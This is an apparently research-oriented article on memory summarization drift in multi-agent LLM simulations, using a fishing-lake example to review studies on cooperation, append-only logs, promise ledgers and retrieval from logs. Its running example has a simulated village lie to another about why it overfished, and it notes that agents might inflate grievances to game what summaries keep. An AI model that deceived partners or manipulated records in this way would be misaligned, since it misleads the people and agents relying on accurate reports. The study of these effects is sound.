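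One part of it used 40 saved positions and gave the model no memory of earlier games. The model chose its orders eight times in each position with each of three prompts, 960 times in all. Chan scored the difference between two sets of orders from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Orders chosen in replays with the same neutral prompt differed by 0.294 on average. Orders chosen with the I Ching prompt differed from the neutral prompt's by 0.329, which wasn't distinguishable from chance. Only the Tarot prompt had a distinguishable effect, with a difference of 0.368.

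Without the neutral replays, 0.329 could easily have been mistaken for an effect. A paired replay of a shared record needs the same safeguard, with some replays comparing the summary with itself. An accurate paraphrase of the faithful record is also useful. If it changes C's decisions as much as the softened version does, the cause may be the wording rather than the missing betrayal.

The full games show another way a comparison can go wrong. After each game, every agent wrote lessons, and in later games the program showed each agent up to eight of these lessons before each set of orders. In one series with the I Ching prompt, the state of Chu invaded the home territory of its rival Qin through a particular corridor in all ten games, at a median of round 4.5. With the neutral prompt, Chu did so in eight of eleven games, but typically about five rounds later. When Chan compared the first ten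 games of two new series, the invasion happened in four games with the I Ching prompt and five with the neutral one. The invasion became more common as a series went on (p = 0.006), while the prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.55). Chu probably invaded in all ten of the original I Ching games because they came late in a series, when the agents had collected many lessons.

Both versions of a shared record should therefore start from the same checkpoint. If the tester takes the softened version from round 80 and the faithful one from round 20, a difference in cooperation may come from the amount of accumulated memory. The study provides little evidence about softening itself, because Chan didn't vary how accurate the lessons were. It also had no full games without memory, so the effect of memory can't be completely separated from other changes over a series.

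Replaying a single round from a checkpoint takes little compute and shows the immediate effect on C's answer to B. Longer replays are needed to see whether the extra 20 tonnes later cause the fish stock to collapse, or whether B cheats again and revives the old dispute. One approach is to replay one round from many checkpoints, then continue for 20 or 30 rounds from those where the record made a difference. The average of the longer replays would overstate the effect on a typical round, because their checkpoints were chosen for showing an effect.

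### More visible history, less cooperation

The best evidence that the content of a record changes cooperation comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the one that ran the rumour chain. Seven openly available models played four repeated games in which a player can gain in the short run by letting the others down, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Before each decision, the agents reasoned in writing and saw everyone's decisions from previous rounds, with the number of rounds shown ranging from 0 to 80.

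Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten it stayed at 95% or more. The size of the fall varied a great deal:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods Game | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
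| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 99.8% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues describe all 18 declines as severe, but Mistral's decline in the Trust Game was only three points. The length of the games is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 500 rounds, but also says that each game had a 99% chance of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500. If the program followed that rule, the average game lasted about 99 rounds, and more than half ended before there were 80 rounds to show.

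With the history removed altogether, six of the seven models cooperated less than 12% of the time in both the Public Goods Game and the Trust Game. Most models cooperated best with a short history of up to five rounds, enough to see that the others had cooperated recently.

To find out whether length or content caused the decline, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less so when they kept more of the real rounds. Since the number of visible rounds stayed the same, the length of the history can't explain the recovery.

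The replacement both removed the real defections and added a long run of good behaviour. Replacing the defections with neutral text would have shown how much each change contributed. Softening mostly removes evidence of harm, and a sentence about resolved tensions provides far less evidence of good faith than 78 rounds of cooperation. The effect of softening could therefore be much smaller than the recovery in this experiment.

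Several models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning when they could see 80 rounds, yet still cooperated at high rates, so they seem to have forgiven the defection rather than overlooked it. For other models, cooperation depended on the prompt. In the game that strained it most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first and 100% when it gave only its decision. A paired replay therefore has to use the original run's prompt, because the same record can have a different effect when agents reason before they act.

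### What a softened record does to measured cooperation

These results suggest that agents could show more measured cooperation with a softened record than with an accurate one. But none of these experiments softened a summary and then measured what the agents did. Liu and colleagues showed their agents exact lists of moves, often with many defections, so their results don't show how agents would respond to one milder sentence about one old betrayal.

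An accurate record could also increase cooperation. A village that expects the others to remember its conduct has a reason to keep its promises, so an accurate record might prevent betrayals that a vague one would allow. If a summary keeps B's offence but drops B's later repayment to C, correcting the record should make C more willing to cooperate.

One agent may also have an accurate record while the others have a softened one. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw only two. In the Trust Game, Llama-4-Scout's long-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. In a three-player game, the group earned less when long-memory agents replaced short-memory ones. On the lake, C might keep its own note of the broken promise while the others read about resolved tensions. A researcher who relied on the shared record might then blame C for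 a quarrel that B started. A third set of replays, in which only C receives the faithful account, would show how much this difference matters.

Cooperation is therefore a poor measure of how well a record works. A researcher who chooses the summarizer that produces more peaceful villages may be choosing the one that loses more betrayals from the record. The summarizer can also distort conclusions about the agents. Suppose C agrees in 60% of replays with the summary and 40% with a faithful record. A paper based on the summary could report that villages forgive most betrayals, but a third of that forgiveness would be due to the summarizer.

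## Choosing a way to keep the record that drifts less

A designer first has to decide which records the program will never rewrite, starting with the raw log, because the program can rebuild everything else from them.

Some recent agent programs go further and compute the current state from the log. In *L3M* (2026), the log is a numbered, time-stamped sequence of records, one per fact. Only one process may write to it, and what the model sees depends on the log alone. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a working state that the program can recompute at any time by replaying the logged events in order. In normal operation, *Springdrift* (2026) adds to its files but never edits existing entries, so a researcher can trace any stored fact to the step that created it. In the lake simulation, a program could compute the fish stock and each village's money by replaying the log. Replaying might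 not reproduce a summary, because a model may write different text the second time, so the log also has to include every summary and its prompt.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the main practical argument for keeping the log, which is that someone can repair an omission in a summary as long as the log survives. It also warns that logs can contain passwords, personal information and false conclusions. If someone has to delete a log entry, every summary derived from it becomes suspect. This matters for a simulation built on interviews with real people, but hardly at all for one about an invented village.

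A saved log helps only if something prompts an agent to check it, so the program also needs a short index of events such as B's betrayal.

### A list of promises and what became of them

The second thing to protect from rewriting is a structured list of commitments, breaches and responses. The entry for round 12 might look like this, with invented log numbers and quotations:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
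| Promise | B to C: "We will take 10 tonnes next round." (log 11.4) |
| Act | B took 25 tonnes in round 12 (log 12.2) |
| Excess | 15 tonnes |
| Motive stated to the environment only | "I want to sell before prices fall." (log 12.2) |
| Motive stated to C | "Our scales were faulty." (log 13.1) |
| Response | C fined B (log 12.5); the log shows no payment |
| Ruling | Breach, by the program's numerical rule |

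The record quotes both motives, so later summarizers don't have to choose between them, and the program can still hide the private one from the villages.

Salle and colleagues used a prompt that would adapt well to this job. They asked a model to list the instructions a user had given a coding agent, with a source quotation for each. An instruction qualified only if the user had stated it explicitly, if later behaviour could clearly follow or violate it, and if it still applied. The model also had to split compound instructions into single ones. By these rules, "we'll be reasonable" is too vague to list, and "10 tonnes and no night fishing" makes two entries. The rule that excludes withdrawn instructions has to change, because a history must include old promises and when they ended.

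The best evidence for a separate list comes from Wang and colleagues, whose small extraction model found over 90% of users' constraints. The program attached the list to the ordinary summary, and a second model then chose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, not much better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Reading the user's messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. But these histories had only one user giving instructions and one round of compression. On the lake, four villages write messages, and two villages may describe the same promise differently.

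The list can also miss an event from the start. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. In IT tasks that needed several facts, agents always succeeded when hand-written patterns filled the fact store. When a model extracted the facts instead, success fell to 40% because the model missed facts the patterns had caught. A designer who still has the raw log can improve the extractor and run it again.

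Entries also go out of date. *LEDGER* (2026) stores the period when each fact was true, its source, and rules for choosing between conflicting sources. Qin (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, gives the agent one current value and keeps the earlier values it replaced. On questions about changed facts, this cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%.

Marking an old entry as withdrawn does not reliably stop agents from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal by default, and agents acted on the old policy. Their remedy was a filter between the memory and the agent. If the villages lower their limit from 10 tonnes to 8 in round 20, the program should present 8 as the current limit and mention 10 only as the limit that applied through round 19.

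### Who decides that a promise was broken

A program can decide whether a promise was broken when both the promise and the catch are numbers. It might count any catch more than 5% over the promised amount as a breach, and it will apply that rule the same way in all forty runs. It can't judge a promise like "we'll go easy on the lake this season". A model can, but the Diplomacy experiments showed that a model's judgments about what counts as a promise aren't always consistent. The villages may also disagree about whether a promise was broken. For example, B could claim that C released it from the promise in a private message.

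For these reasons the ruling needs its own field, with the name of the rule, model or person that produced it. A researcher who finds the 5% rule too strict can then change the rulings in every run without altering the quotations. People who check a sample of rulings should also see cases the program did not count as breaches, since a missed breach never appears in the list of breaches.

Whether the agents should see the ruling depends on the study. If the shared record says that B committed a breach, the villages can't appeal the Game Master's ruling and have less room to argue over whether B cheated. In a study of such arguments, the agents should see the promise and the catch and decide for themselves whether there was a breach. If C then accuses B, the accusation goes into the list as a separate event, recorded as something C said.

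### What each summary is made from

Agents still need a readable account of the run, and the program can produce one in four ways. It can rebuild the account from the raw log each time. It can append an entry for each new block of rounds and leave the old entries alone. It can also merge block summaries in layers or rewrite one summary in place.

The table compares how many tokens each method uses under the assumptions used earlier. A run has 1,000 rounds of 300 tokens each, and the program updates the record every 20 rounds. Summaries are 2,000 tokens each, but appended entries are 200. Four villages and the Game Master read the whole record every round. The figures leave out the latest unsummarized rounds, which the agents need under every method.

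| Method | Calls | Tokens the summarizer reads | Tokens it writes | Tokens the agents read | Most passes for any event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 50 | 0.4 million | 0.10 million | 9.8 million | 50 |
| Append | 50 | 0.3 million | 0.01 million | 24.5 million | 1 |
| Layers of ten | 103 | 1.1 million | 0.21 million | 9.8 million | 3 |
| In place, with a rebuild every 200 rounds | 50 | 1.3 million | 0.10 million | 9.8 million | 10 |
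| Rebuild every time | 50 | 7.7 million | 0.10 million | 9.8 million | 1 |

Layering needs 103 calls because the program has to merge the unfinished layers again after almost every block to keep the record current.

Most of the cost comes from reading the record. Before the agents' reading is counted, rebuilding the record from the log every time costs about nineteen times as much as rewriting it in place, but with that reading included it costs only about 70% more. Appending is the cheapest way to write the record, but it is the most expensive method to use because the record grows to 10,000 tokens by the end. Some providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of successive prompts, which would lower the cost of a record whose beginning never changes. If every reader received the full log instead, they would read about 750 million tokens in total.

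In-place rewriting is weakest on questions about the past. In *PACMI* (2026), a memory that a model updated in place answered only 42% of the questions about earlier values, because the updates had overwritten those values. The paper's own method and a system of linked notes both keep old entries, and they answered nearly all of the questions.

Appending avoids this, but earlier entries can still influence later ones. When Zhang and colleagues forbade changes to earlier puzzle lessons, accuracy rose by 7 points, and by 27 when they also hid those lessons from the model that wrote new ones. But a summarizer with no access to the past may miss that a catch of 25 tonnes breaks a promise from the previous block. A reasonable compromise is to give it only the new rounds and the open promises from the list.

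Rebuilding doesn't carry over old errors, but each version is written afresh, so a fact can be in one version and missing from the next. If every rebuild has an independent 60% chance of including B's betrayal, it appears or disappears between successive versions 48% of the time. C might fine B for it in one block and seem to forget it in the next. The last rebuild also needs a model that can take 300,000 tokens in one prompt.

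For most long runs, layers or occasional rebuilds offer the best tradeoff. Either one cuts the number of passes from 50 to ten or fewer and raises total token use by less than 10%.

### Checking the record against the log

Lam and colleagues propose a schedule for such corrections in their SSGM framework, which works in four steps:

1. The program keeps a changing memory, an append-only ledger of raw observations, and a small set of protected core facts.
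2. When an agent needs the past, the program searches the changing memory and removes entries that the agent may not see or that nobody has used for a long time.
3. When an agent proposes a new entry, the program tests whether it contradicts a core fact and rejects it if it does.
4. Every N steps, the program reconciles the changing memory with the ledger and corrects what has drifted.

The framework measures drift as one minus the similarity in meaning between the memory and the truth. Suppose that each rewrite adds at most ε of drift and that reconciliation leaves at most ρ behind. After T rewrites without correction, the drift can reach T · ε. With a correction every N rewrites, it can't exceed

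N · ε + ρ,

however long the run. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.02, for example, fifty rewrites could produce a drift of 0.50, and correcting the memory after every tenth rewrite would hold it to 0.12.

SSGM is still an untested proposal, and the proof assumes that reconciliation works, which is the part that most needs testing. Lam and colleagues do not say how the program should find the rounds it needs to recheck. If it rereads the whole ledger, reconciliation is a rebuild and takes as much work. If it searches the ledger only for what the memory mentions, it won't find events that the memory has lost entirely.

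Two of its safeguards would also do little for B's betrayal. "Tensions over quotas were resolved" doesn't logically contradict "B broke its promise to C", so the sentence would pass the test in step 3. The removal of unused entries in step 2 could even make matters worse. SSGM gives an entry that nobody has used for Δ rounds the weight

exp(−(Δ/η)^κ),

where η and κ set the speed and shape of the decay. With η = 10 and κ = 1, an entry that has gone unused since round 12 has a weight of 0.06 in round 40, so the program would probably withhold the betrayal just before B asks C for another favour.

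Lam and colleagues acknowledge that checking every update also slows the agent down, and that a strict contradiction test can reject real changes, such as a new catch limit. Running the reconciliation between rounds would reduce the slowdown. If the core facts were dated, the test would be less likely to reject real changes, since a limit of 8 tonnes from round 20 doesn't contradict a limit of 10 tonnes before it.

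### Returning to the log when a summary is not enough

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested TierMem, a program that checks the log only when a question seems to require it. TierMem stores the raw history in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens, and each summary links to the pages it came from. For each question, a small model called the router reads the retrieved summaries and decides whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, the program opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the others for up to three rounds.

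The team tested TierMem on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations:

| What the system may use | Accuracy on LoCoMo | Input tokens per LoCoMo question | Accuracy on LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% |
| Summaries, with the log when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% |
| The raw log every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% |

So TierMem recovers about four fifths of what the summaries lost on LoCoMo, and a little over half of what they lost on LongMemEval. The paper reports a 54% saving in input tokens on LoCoMo, but that figure leaves out the tokens the router reads. The saving is 46% when those are included, as they are in the table.

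Access to the log accounts for most of the gain. Without the links, the program had to search all the pages, but accuracy was still 83.6%. The links helped mainly on questions sent to the log, where they raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%. They also let a person check where a sentence came from, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

The router typically fails by accepting a vague summary. It sent 39% of the questions to the log, but these included only 72% of the questions for which the log made the difference. In one of the paper's error analyses, the router relied on summaries that lacked the necessary evidence in 148 of 431 cases. Many of the lost details were the kind that matter on the lake. For example, a summary might replace "Sweden" with "her home country" and still seem relevant.

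After each round of testing, the team could also add details found in the log to the summaries. By the third round, average token use had fallen by 39%, with accuracy almost unchanged. But the questions were the same each time, so the savings would be smaller in a simulation where new questions keep coming up.

All these questions were explicit, but C doesn't ask about round 12 before it answers B's request, so the simulation program has to supply the question. Before any decision that involves B, the program could use the list and the linked log entries to look up which promises B had made to the village making it and whether B kept them, then send that village the answer. This would also be fairer than leaving the search to the agents, because every village would get the same help.

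Linking a claim to log entries doesn't guarantee that the log supports it. *Memory Is a Derivation* points out that a memory's citations may cover only part of its evidence, and that true facts can combine into an unsupported claim. If B took 25 tonnes in round 12 and the fish stock collapsed in round 30, a summary could link to both entries and say that B caused the collapse, which the log doesn't show. In the paper's experiments, models didn't consistently reject such combinations, even when they could check the wider history. A person should review sentences that explain why something happened, even when every link works.

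### The model, its instructions and the length limit

A stronger summarizer seems unlikely to make most of these measures unnecessary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most models stated broader conclusions than the texts did, and newer models tended to do worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the AgingBench results for later models were similar, with Claude Haiku 5.5 losing more facts than Haiku 4.5.

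An accurate summary can still omit everything C needs, so the designer also has to specify in the prompt what to keep. The best wording depends on the material. Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare a summarizing prompt from Anthropic with one from the coding agent Pi. Pi's prompt kept an average of 14.5 points more of the constraints in histories of tool use and research, but Anthropic's did slightly better in chats. The designer should therefore compare prompts on logs from a pilot run instead of choosing one by reputation.

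The agents' own wording also affects what a summary keeps. In the tool-use histories, introducing a constraint as important raised its retention from 24% to 38% with one prompt. If villages can see the record, they may learn to call every grievance important. A list that records promises by fixed rules is harder to manipulate this way.

Another choice is how much text to summarize in each pass. In the same experiments, summarizers kept up to about 90% of the constraints in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but at best 36% with a similar prompt setup at 100,000 tokens, although the summaries were about the same length. Shorter blocks preserve more per pass, but in-place rewriting then requires more passes. If each of ten passes keeps 90%, 35% of the oldest constraints survive, almost the same as after one long pass. Layers and appended entries can use short blocks without this compounding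 loss.

Low temperature slows the drift of a fixed text, and the study of scientific summaries recommends it. It also makes a summary easier to reproduce, but it can't correct a bias that a model shows at every temperature.

The safest way to handle the length limit is to reserve separate space for the list of promises, so that the events of a busy fishing season can't take it up. If a summary is too long, the program should request a shorter one and, if that is also too long, stop with an error instead of cutting off the end.

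The designer should keep the same method and model for the whole run. Suppose the first 25 rewrites use a model that keeps 98% of the facts each time, and an upgrade then replaces it with one that keeps 90%. After 50 rewrites, 4% of the earliest facts remain, compared with 36% if the first model had continued. The retention curve bends sharply at the upgrade, in round 500, and a reader could easily conclude that records deteriorate once events reach a certain age, because the curve doesn't separate the effect of age from that of the new model. If a provider withdraws a model during a study, the researcher can run both models on the same saved inputs from before the change and report the two retention rates separately.

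### What summaries do well

For some purposes a summary is better than a complete store. In Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks, the user revised a fact, and the agent had to act on the latest version. The success rates in three kinds of work were:

| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary that a model rewrites | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| A structured list of current facts | 95% | 75% | 100% |
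| Passages that a search retrieves | 70% | 35% | 45% |

Search returned old and new values together without marking which were current, whereas a rewritten summary tends to keep only the latest. Combining the list with retrieved passages did worse than the list alone, because the passages reintroduced outdated values. Even when a search had found the latest value, agents acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. These series had four to six sessions each, so they provide little evidence about the fiftieth rewrite, and each success rate is based on about 25 tests at most. They do show that giving an agent more of the past can make its decisions worse.

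Replaying the full history usually gave the right answer about revised facts, but it was the most expensive memory method. The best alternative for each kind of work gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar.

Repeated overwriting can also work over a long run if training teaches the system what to keep. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, gave agents in simple simulated worlds a Recurrent Summary Memory. An agent sees up to its last 32 steps in full and a summary of everything earlier. Every 32 steps, the program replaces the summary with one made from the old summary and those steps. The team trained the agents on tasks of up to 500 steps, then tested them for 4,000 steps without further training.

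In one world, an agent has to repeatedly find a key and then a door in a dark room. In the last 500 steps of the long test, agents with the overwritten summary reached 46 doors, while agents that kept their full history reached 28. In a maze, the summary agents reached 26.6 goals and the full-history agents reached 0.8. The summary agents used about 1% as much memory.

However, this is four lists of numbers rather than a text summary, and during training the rewards from later decisions shaped every earlier rewrite. A language model that condenses round 12 gets no such feedback when C needs the information in round 41. The agents that kept everything were also handling much longer histories than any they had trained on, which may explain part of their collapse.

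The long tests also gave the agents repeated chances to see the same information, since the key stayed in one place. The experiment closest to B's betrayal was a maze in which a cue appeared only once, at the first step. The overwritten memory kept that cue every time, but the team ran this maze only at the length used in training.

The results for text and for trained memories both suggest recording different parts of the lake simulation in different ways. A short summary, rewritten in place, can describe who is currently negotiating with whom and what each village plans to do. Past events should go in appended or layered summaries and in the list of promises, all with links to the log. The program should calculate amounts, limits and counts itself. None of the studies above tests this combination in a simulation with several agents, so anyone who adopts it still has to plant test events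 and measure which ones survive in the record.

### What a published study should report

Readers can judge how far summarization may have affected a result only if the study gives:

- the summarizer's exact version, temperature and full prompt, and the round of any change;
- what each summary was made from, how often the program updated it, and how many passes the oldest events went through;
- the length limit, what happened to summaries that exceeded it, and how often that occurred;
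- what each agent could read besides the shared record, including private notes and retrieved passages;
- who or what decided that a promise was broken, and how often people agreed with a sample of those rulings;
- how many planted events the record omitted, softened or made harsher, with the number of runs and an interval for each rate;
- whether the main finding held in paired replays with a record checked against the log;
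- where to find the raw log and the saved versions of the record, or the reason for withholding them.
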